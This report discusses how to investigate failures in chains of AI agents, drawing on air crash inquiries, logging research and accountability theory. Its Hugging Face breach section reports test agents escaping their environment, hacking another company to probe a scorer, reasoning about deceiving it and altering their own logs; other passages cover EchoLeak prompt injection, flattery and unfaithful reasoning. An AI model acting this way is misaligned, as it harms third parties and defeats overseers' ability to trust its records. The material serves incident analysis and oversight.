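- Software and electronics: an affidavit quoted in The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026) includes forensic analysis of both among the normal steps of an investigation. In May 2026, investigators also retrieved data from an engine monitoring unit.
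- Paper records: these include maintenance, operating and training records.
- People: the team interviewed the surviving passenger, other 787 pilots, colleagues who had flown with the crew, and the staff who prepared the aircraft.
- Medical and psychological evidence: the team studied postmortem reports and conducted a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind. The court filing doesn't say whose.
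- Tests: the government told India's Supreme Court about four simulations, as The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) describes.

Some of this work depends on the companies whose products are being examined. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) attributes part of the delay to engine analysis by GE Aerospace. The investigator-in-charge supervises such work, so the investigation has more control than the hospital would have if B's operator examined B.

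How far back investigators should look is also in dispute. On 30 November 2026, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to examine the aircraft's complete technical history, including an electrical failure in January 2022. The federation wants to know whether anyone identified and fixed the underlying fault before the aircraft returned to service. Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash* quotes it as saying that it isn't suggesting the incident necessarily caused the crash.

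The captain's father and other petitioners have asked the Supreme Court for an independent investigation. Mishra reports in *AAIB tells Supreme Court AI171 crash probe may conclude within six weeks* that the bureau, which is part of the Ministry of Civil Aviation, argues that the law does not allow a parallel inquiry. The bureau also says that the law forbids it to publish the cockpit audio. Withholding the audio protects the crew's privacy and may encourage witnesses to talk, but outsiders then have to trust the bureau's account of a crucial recording.

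In its affidavit, the bureau said media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". Companies in a chain of AI agents could have a stronger reason to withhold information, because they would expect the other side to use their disclosures in a claim for money.

In July 2026, the bureau had completed 49 of 66 procedural steps and expected a draft final report by October. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that on 18 November the government told the court the work was nearly finished and asked for another two to three weeks. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that in early December, almost 18 months after the crash, there was still no final report or publication date.

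### Lion Air 610

Investigators did explain an earlier crash. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) a year later.

The flight data recorder held 1,790 parameters and about 69 hours of data from 19 flights. Two of the parameters were readings from the aircraft's left and right sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They should have been close, but they differed by about 21 degrees throughout the last flight. At one point, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read −3.

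A difference between two sensors doesn't show which is wrong. But the recorder held data from earlier flights, and the 21-degree difference first appeared on the flight before the accident. Engineers had replaced the left sensor just before that flight to try to fix faulty speed and altitude displays. Together, the recorder data and the maintenance log suggested that the replacement sensor was at fault.

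The false readings activated MCAS, software that lowers the aircraft's nose when it detects a high angle of attack. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the data show at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. Near the end, the pilots' inputs became shorter than the automatic commands, and the aircraft went into a steep descent.

To explain why one bad sensor could lead to this, investigators needed evidence that wasn't on the recorder:

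| Question | Where investigators looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the sensor wrong? | The sensor's history and the repair company, Xtra Aerospace | Someone had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair |
| Why did nobody notice? | Installation procedures and tests with a sensor of known bias | The installation test had not detected the error |
| Why was there no warning that the sensors disagreed? | The aircraft's design and manuals | The warning for a difference above 10 degrees wasn't available on this aircraft |
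| Why didn't engineers fix the problem overnight? | The previous crew's fault report | It left out two important symptoms |
| Why could MCAS act on a false reading? | Design and certification records | KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate |

The previous crew had the same faulty sensor, and MCAS had repeatedly lowered the nose on their flight too. They stopped it by switching off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the aircraft's tail. Their fault report didn't mention that they had switched off the trim, or that the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had activated. The next crew also had no information about MCAS in their flight manual or training.

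The bad sensor therefore didn't make a crash inevitable. It was dangerous because MCAS took its data from that sensor alone, as KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes. In March 2019, another 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia after false angle-of-attack readings. Both aircraft had this weakness, and better work at one repair company would not have removed it.

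Investigators often describe such accidents with the Swiss cheese model, which Winfield and colleagues summarise. Each safety measure is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. For Lion Air, the slices included the repair, the installation test, the fault report and certification. The glove order had slices too, since each of the three agents could have prevented the mistake. The model is useful for finding what to improve, but not for deciding which company should pay.

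### What would carry over to chains of agents

Flight recorders are useful partly because of arrangements outside the device. Most chains of agents have only some of these:

| In aviation | In a chain of agents from different companies |
|---|---|
| Rules specify a minimum set of parameters | A2A standardises messages, but leaves many fields optional and doesn't cover prompts, memory or model versions |
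| Wreckage often survives for examination | An agent's earlier state survives only if someone saves it |
| Manufacturers take part in the investigation | The operator's cooperation depends on a contract, a court order or goodwill |
| A public body can examine the aircraft and its records | There is usually no such body for an ordinary business dispute |

Unlike an aircraft, a software agent can be copied exactly. B's operator could save B's memory and prompts before each large order. Saving them after a failure may be too late, because B's memory changes as B works.

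The hospital could also keep old records for comparison, as the Lion Air recorder did. If deliveries always matched the requested number of boxes until last month, something probably changed then. The hospital could ask B's operator only for the changes made around that time. This wouldn't help with a new supplier or a first order.

A $540 glove order would not justify an investigation on the scale of flight 171's, but most safety investigations are much smaller. Winfield and colleagues note that individual airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands a year, often within days or weeks. These usually aim to identify risks within a single organisation. The procurement company could investigate B in this way, but it would still need help from the hospital and the supplier to find out what "usual" meant or why C accepted the order.

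### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, called an ethical black box. It would record internal data as well as what the robot sensed and did. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how this might work for a robot with an "ethical governor", a part that decides which actions are acceptable. The box would store the governor's internal states just before an accident, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why" the governor made a wrong decision.

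*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later turned the proposal into a draft standard. It defines the box as a device or software module that securely records data from sensors, movements and control decisions. The box is for social robots, which work among people in places such as homes and hospitals, and it covers near misses as well as accidents.

The researchers have also staged accidents to test the idea. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers played witnesses and investigators. Even with data from the box, the investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the data. Role-playing volunteers have no money or reputation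 at stake, so such exercises can't show how real companies would behave.

The claim that a log can show "exactly why" an agent acted is too strong for language-model agents. If a governor follows written rules, its log can show which rule it applied. A language model's output comes from calculations on very many values, and storing them all would not by itself give an investigator a reason in words. The Lion Air data included the commands that MCAS issued, but investigators had to study the system's design to learn why it relied on one sensor.

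Privacy is another difficulty. A recorder in a care robot could capture a patient's private life, and one in B would hold the business data that opaque execution protects. Encryption and limits on access could reduce the risk, but someone has to decide who may read the recordings. Winfield and colleagues give the fictional example of a care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. Her family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and a recorder that only the manufacturer can read wouldn't change that.

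A chain of agents would need a box at each company, with shared identifiers to link the boxes' entries. If the hospital could open A's box but nobody could compel the procurement company to open B's, the hospital would have a detailed account of why its own agent wrote "12 of the usual gloves" but no explanation for "12 cases".

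## What internal evidence would explain an agent's failure?

An explanation for "12 cases" would have to come from inside B. Investigators can have several kinds of access to an agent, and each helps with a different question about the glove order:

| Access | What the investigator gets | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hop records | The messages between A and B, and between B and C | At which agent did "12" become "12 cases"? |
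| Permission to query B | B's replies to new requests | How does B read a request with no unit today? |
| Internal logs | B's prompts, memory, reasoning and tool calls at the time of the order | Did B see an earlier order by the case, or a page in C's catalogue? |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up B's model, which allow the investigator to run it and inspect its calculations | How likely was the model to write "cases", and how much did the earlier order change that? |
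| Developer documents | Change logs, training records, test results and internal messages | Why did the operator tell B to buy in cases, and did anyone know that B guessed units? |

Each kind of access is usually harder to get than the one above it, but having one doesn't provide the others. An investigator with the model's weights but no logs could run the model but wouldn't know what input to give it. Different companies may also hold different parts of the evidence. If B's operator rents its model, the operator has the system prompt and the logs, while the model's supplier has the weights and the training records, so the hospital would need help from both.

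### What to collect after an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of a failure into three groups:

- System factors are part of how developers built the agent. They include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools and assembles its inputs.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
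- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts. The term refers to visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

An instruction to buy in cases would be a system factor, the missing unit would be a contextual factor, and B's failure to consider asking would be a cognitive error. All three could have contributed to the same order.

Ezell and colleagues then match each type of evidence to the causes it can test. System prompts and change logs help investigators identify system factors, while the user's request and tool details help them identify contextual factors. Few types of evidence help identify cognitive errors. The main ones are the agent's reasoning, its responses and actions, and whatever investigators need to reconstruct the incident.

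They also separate what a developer should report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. An incident report should name the exact versions of the model and the system. The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it.

These records may not last long. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If the hospital noticed the surplus gloves only at a quarterly stock check, the most useful log could already be gone.

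EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why public information may not be enough to explain an agent's failure. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The public accounts fit both explanations. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need Copilot's activity logs and reasoning, and documentation of its defences, to diagnose the problem properly.

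Developer documents sometimes explain a failure simply. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a system prompt change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A month earlier, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all of its own records, but it said only that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Even full access to internal records may therefore not identify a definite cause when a failure comes from training.

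### Memory, context and reasoning

When an agent fails because someone attacked it, investigators need to know where the harmful information came from. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what to record in these cases.

They recommend logging everything an agent reads from its memory or writes to it. Suppose someone planted a false "usual order" in B's memory in March, and B used it in July. A copy of B's memory made in July would contain the false entry, but only a log of the changes could show how it got there.

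They also recommend saving the agent's full context, meaning all the text available to the model at each step, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Manipulated text may appear in the context only briefly and leave no trace elsewhere. For outside data such as C's catalogue, the log should contain a version number or, if there isn't one, a full copy. The log should also include the reasoning tokens, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, because some attacks target the reasoning.

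The rest of the list covers several gaps in a hop record, including the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task, all messages between agents, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. If B's operator says its staff approve large orders, the log should show whether anyone approved this one.

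Neither paper tests its list by comparing investigations of the same failures with and without the recommended evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues do not settle how companies could store so much data efficiently or which items should be compulsory.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and determined the next day that the activity was likely related to the attack.

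OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked, according to an OpenAI conference presentation described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). For about a week after the intrusion, OpenAI had extensive records of the attack but didn't know that its own agents had carried it out.

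In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had carried out the attack to look in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. A month later, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, gave a different account based on the agents' internal records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

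An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer might download the same files, so Hugging Face's logs alone might not be enough to tell them apart. The agents' reasoning provided more evidence. An AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged their apparent motives. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. Fortune's earlier account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the tags in detail.

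The reasoning also revealed a mistaken belief. The agents had already found a way to produce the codes that would earn a passing score, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed without attacking anyone. Investigators needed the agents' reasoning to discover this belief and information from OpenAI to know it was false.

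### What the investigators had and what they lacked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had far more evidence than the hospital could expect, but every part of it had gaps:

| Evidence | What they had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | A small share of messages that agents sent by other routes |
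| Transcripts with raw reasoning | About 1,300 | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Times of individual actions | Estimates, checked against 20 exact times | Exact times for nearly all actions |
| The main model | Its past outputs | Any chance to question or rerun it |
| The model's training | Some information from OpenAI | An investigation of how training led to the behaviour |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and said even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was presumably a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out experiments on the model that did most of the damage.

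The choice of transcripts also affected what the investigators concluded. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit, with a much larger set chosen by a simpler search, they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. B's operator could unintentionally mislead an investigator in the same way by handing over only the entries that mention gloves.

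The agents had also tried to make their recorded actions look legitimate to the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler alterations. An internal log is therefore not necessarily more reliable than a hop record, particularly if the agent can interfere with the software that writes the log.

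The three investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, with about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description. The investigators found no specific case of Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

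These problems explain much of the cautious wording in their report. The investigators write that they "did not see" successful message deletions and "cannot rule out" that some occurred. They also say they don't know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes would help. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigation was limited to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later.

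METR has argued that an independent investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's own report includes some of the missing history. It says that agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages in May, after some of them received tasks they couldn't complete with the access they had. The main model's agents had trained while such messages were possible, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they learned the habit then. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (making agents behave as their developers intend) as of security.

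The report also describes human decisions that no agent's transcript could explain. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. In the glove dispute, similar evidence might show that the procurement company had received another customer's complaint about surplus cases months earlier and ignored it.

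### Does stated reasoning explain behaviour?

Reasoning logs can show things that a list of actions can't. Many agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." This is hard to read as an honest misunderstanding of the rules.

But the reasoning is also text that the model generates, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

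*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints. It gave them pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and counted how often they gave the same answer to both with a plausible justification for each. This happened in 13% of pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude did poorly on the hint test but almost perfectly on this one, so there is no single rate at which a model's reasoning is honest. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer agents may behave differently.

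The 25% figure shows how little an omission can prove. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an earlier order in B's memory caused "12 cases". Suppose also that B mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it is real and never when it isn't. If B's reasoning doesn't mention the earlier order, the probability that it was the cause becomes

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

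The missing mention has hardly changed the estimate. If B mentioned real influences 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 9%.

In the Hugging Face investigation, investigators found many agents reasoning about how to deceive the automated scorer, but only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The reasoning about the scorer is fairly strong evidence because the agents wrote it down and then acted on it. The near-absence of reasoning about people is weaker evidence, since agents may not write down everything that affects what they do.

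Training can widen this gap. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, which may be one reason the agents wrote so openly about cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. If newer models' reasoning is less informative, B's operator could make B's logs less useful just by upgrading its model.

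An investigator can test a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and running the agent again, within the limits of replay. If B's reasoning cites the earlier order, but B writes "cases" just as often without that order in its memory, the order probably made little difference. With access to the model's weights, the investigator could also measure how the change affects the probability of each word and look for the internal features that influence it. These tests wouldn't rely on B's own account, although researchers still have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.

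### Secrecy and independent investigators

Opaque execution protects prices and customer orders, but vendors also have other reasons to keep this evidence private. A model's training methods may be trade secrets, and an agent's logs may hold personal data protected by the GDPR. Disclosure can also create security risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident to force a company to reveal confidential information in its report.

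These are good reasons not to publish everything, but a company can still share some of the evidence with some people. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company logs from the evidence it discloses. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes, in which investigators work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection to the model.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators read unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. OpenAI let them quote only thirty extracts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check the hidden material, but they at least have an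 outsider's judgement of whether it matters.

The arrangement still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR took no payment apart from the computing credit, but the investigators acknowledge that they considered whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators may lack the expertise to do such work themselves, and that a private investigation doesn't by itself make a company accountable to the public.

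The glove dispute might not need a $400,000 analysis, because B's log of a single order could be short enough for one person to read in an afternoon. An independent investigator could tell the hospital whether B's memory contained an earlier order placed by the case, without revealing prices or other customers' orders. The hospital and the procurement company would need to agree on an investigator, and on which records the investigator could see, before any failure. Otherwise, B's operator could choose which dates and files to share.

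## Is knowing who did it the same as knowing why it happened?

A signed copy of B's order for 12 cases would prove that B sent it, even if the procurement company refused to share B's logs. The hospital would then know who introduced the word "cases" but not why. Conversely, if an AI company announced that one of its models often treats a number without a unit as a number of cases, the hospital would have a likely reason for its surplus. It still wouldn't know which agent made the error, because B, C or an undisclosed agent such as D could have been running that model.

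The hospital may need to know both who did it and why it happened, depending on what it wants to do with the answers. Research on accountability, which began with governments and older kinds of software, helps separate the two questions.

### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only supplying information.

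Bovens had public bodies in the European Union in mind, but his definition also fits the glove dispute. The procurement company is the actor, its contract can oblige it to explain itself, and the hospital or a court is the forum. B can't be the actor, because nobody can fine software or make it pay for surplus gloves.

A forum can use an attributable record to identify which company to question, but the record doesn't contain the answers. Bovens makes a similar point about transparency, which can give a forum the information it needs but doesn't oblige anyone to examine it. If the procurement company published all of B's messages, the hospital would still need someone obliged to explain "12 cases".

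When many people contribute to a decision, a forum may struggle to tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to deal with this:

- Corporate: the organisation answers as a whole.
- Hierarchical: the person at the top answers for everyone.
- Collective: any member can answer for the whole group.
- Individual: each person answers for their own contribution.

The corporate approach lets the hospital hold the procurement company to account without finding out which employee wrote B's instructions. It works less well across a chain, because the three companies don't form one organisation. Bovens considers the individual approach fairer when a forum imposes penalties, but it requires much more knowledge of what happened inside the company.

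### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. She used an account of blame in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. When many people contribute to a harm, its most visible cause is often far from where someone made the important decision.

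The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a standard example. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed switch, and fewer safety features than earlier models. Each person involved could think their own part was too small to make them responsible.

AI models add more parties who may be responsible for a failure. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies often build on models that others have trained for general use. If the developer of such a model didn't make clear what it was suitable for, the developer may share the blame. In the glove order, that developer would not appear in either hop record.

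Cooper and colleagues also use the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who brought it about, while accountability depends on what others are entitled to demand of that person. An attributable record, which shows only who sent which message, establishes neither. B's signature proves that B sent the order, but not that the order caused the surplus, since C's warehouse might have sent full cases anyway.

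### When does a company owe an explanation?

Explanations take time, so nobody can expect one for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of doctors. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced ones mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

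They identify three conditions under which society usually expects an explanation:

1. The decision affected someone other than the person who made it.
2. Knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, for example in claiming compensation or making better decisions later.
3. There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as unreliable information, a strange result or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

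The glove order meets all three. The hospital has 108 boxes too many, it could make a claim or change how it writes requests, and the delivery was strange enough to justify a question because it was ten times the expected 12 boxes.

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a useful explanation shows how much a particular input influenced the result. It might list the main factors, show whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or explain why similar cases led to different decisions. The hospital's own records could reveal an inconsistency between two similar orders, but explaining it would take evidence from inside B.

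*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes using cryptography to prove to outsiders that a system followed a rule fixed in advance, even if the rule stays secret. This could show that B treated the hospital like every other customer. But a language model may not follow a fixed rule when it guesses a unit, and the proof wouldn't show that the rule was sensible. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it implies that the software is answerable instead of the people who build, own and run it.

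Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval proposed "decision provenance", which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises as tracing the data that went into a decision, and the effects that followed, across company boundaries. Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Singh later argued for "reviewable" decision-making, in which companies also record the human choices around a system. For the glove order, this would include who let B place orders without supervision and what tests they had run first. Such records could reveal carelessness at the procurement company even if nobody learned why B wrote "cases".

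*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) makes a related distinction about software releases. It separates provenance (where something came from) and traceability (how things relate to one another) from justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the release). The procurement company could have a perfect record of B's last update and still have had no good reason to install it.

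### Who wrote it, but not why

Implicit Execution Tracing (IET) shows how far attribution can go without any explanation of why something happened. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how IET uses only the text itself to identify which agent wrote each part when several agents have contributed and the logs are gone.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and choosing among those with high scores. Under IET, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others. The favoured tokens depend on the preceding token, so no word is favoured throughout. An auditor with a register of the keys later checks the text 64 tokens at a time to see which agent's key best fits the token choices. A change in the best-fitting key marks where one agent stopped and another began.

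A simplified calculation shows why this needs a fairly long text. Suppose a key marks half the possible words at each point as favoured, and the agent picks a favoured word 70% of the time. In 64 words, about 45 would be favoured, compared with about 32 in anyone else's text. Someone else's text would reach 45 by luck only about once in 1,000 tries. In a five-word instruction, however, four or more words would be favoured by luck almost one time in five.

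Nian and colleagues tested IET on groups of four to six agents, all using the same small model. IET assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two language models judging from the text alone got 19% to 32% right, little better than guessing.

IET works only if every agent uses its key, and Nian and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and do not consider forgery. Heavy rewriting also weakens the signal. IET might still help reveal undisclosed sub-delegation. If D had a registered key and B copied a long reply from D word for word, an auditor could find D's pattern in B's message. B could avoid detection by rewording the reply, and an order such as "12 cases" is too short to test.

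Even a perfect result would not explain the mistake. The pattern depends on the key and the preceding token, not on B's memory, its instructions or the catalogue it read, so it looks the same in a correct passage and a wrong one.

Knowing who wrote each passage may not even be enough to find the agent at fault. Nian and colleagues had a small model look for that agent in logs from the Who&When benchmark. With every agent's name shown, the model was right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it read the log. With the names removed, it was right in at most 4%. Using IET to restore them raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%. The model was old and weak, and newer ones do better, but part of the difficulty remains because the names don't show which agent made the mistake that mattered.

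### Why it happened, but not whose agent did it

Suppose the hospital has only its request and a delivery of 120 boxes, and B, C and D all use models from the same developer. The announcement about the model that misreads bare numbers then gives the hospital a plausible cause but no company to hold responsible.

Records of which agent was running the faulty version would narrow this down, but companies may not have them. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing and running software, 27 of them for AI models and agents. None included a fingerprint of an agent's full configuration (its model version, instructions, tools and settings) in its default record. On 16 of the 27 AI platforms, the default was a version number reached through a label that could later point to a different version. This single-author preprint covers what the platforms document, so some companies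 may keep better records of their own.

Outsiders have even less evidence. Azarang cites a study of nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models for others. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one described in its documentation.

A known defect may also be the wrong explanation for a particular order. B could have been running the faulty version but written "cases" because of an old entry in its memory. If reruns showed a higher error rate with the faulty version, the defect would be a more likely cause, but as with vague instructions, there could still be doubt about any one order.

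### What each purpose requires

People often reduce responsibility to the question of who must pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* criticises this habit because it neglects other reasons for holding someone responsible. After the glove order, the companies might have five different aims:

| Purpose | Do they need to know who? | Do they need to know why? |
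|---|---|---|
| Paying compensation | Yes | Only if liability depends on fault |
| Punishing | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing the agent | Yes, but without proof that would convince an outsider | Usually |
| Preventing similar failures elsewhere | No | Usually |
| Clearing the innocent | Yes, and this may be enough for a company | Often, for a person |

To get compensation, the hospital must show which company broke its obligations and that the breach caused the surplus. Proving a breach of contract may not require knowing why B wrote "cases". A negligence claim would require more, such as evidence that the procurement company never tested B on orders without a unit. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the company's reasons don't affect whether it must pay.

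Punishment needs a stronger basis, because different conduct can produce the same message. An operator that told B to change "boxes" to "cases" so the operator would earn a larger commission deserves harsher treatment than one whose model made an unlucky guess. As with the fuel switches on Air India 171, a record of the action alone doesn't show whether it was deliberate or accidental.

To repair B, its operator has to know what to change. Deleting an old memory entry won't help if the cause is a line in the system prompt. But the operator doesn't need a signed record to confirm that B sent the order, because it can check its own logs.

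Other companies can fix a known defect without learning whose agent caused the hospital's surplus. They can also prevent some failures without fully explaining them. For example, reading back the total number of boxes would catch this mistake whatever its cause.

C can clear itself with B's signed order for 12 cases if it had no duty to query large orders. But an employee who wrote B's instructions may need an explanation of the order, to prove that the instructions didn't lead B to write "cases". Post Office branch managers in Britain were in a similar position. Courts convicted hundreds of them on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The records showed whose branch was short of money, but clearing the managers depended on showing that the software could have created the shortfall.

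### Leaving the investigation to whoever pays

Some people would say that the hospital should stop investigating once it knows who was responsible. If the procurement company has to pay, it has a reason to find the cause itself, and better access to B than anyone else. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes a related proposal for privacy by Daniel Weitzner and colleagues, who suggested making data leaks easy to trace and using existing law to punish those responsible, instead of relying only on restricting access to data. Bovens likewise says that the prospect of sanctions can push organisations to find better ways of working.

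This is a good argument when one company bears the losses and controls the cause. If each surplus costs the procurement company $540 and finding the cause takes $2,000 of staff time, the investigation pays for itself once it prevents four more surpluses.

It works less well when many companies share a defect. If the same model causes one surplus at each of 50 companies, the total loss is $27,000, but no company has lost enough to justify a $2,000 investigation. A company that does investigate has little reason to share its findings with competitors. A company might also choose a cheaper response, such as changing its contract to make customers pay for surplus stock. If the attribution is wrong and C has to pay, C will search its own agent for a fault that isn't there.

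### Explanations made to fit

An attributable record is also harder to invent than an explanation, because outsiders can check its signature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, and an AI model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its output. The procurement company could blame an old memory entry that it has since deleted, and the hospital could not check.

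For this reason, an untested explanation deserves little weight, especially if it comes from a company that benefits from it. Looking for causes is still worthwhile, because reruns and records made before the dispute can test some explanations.

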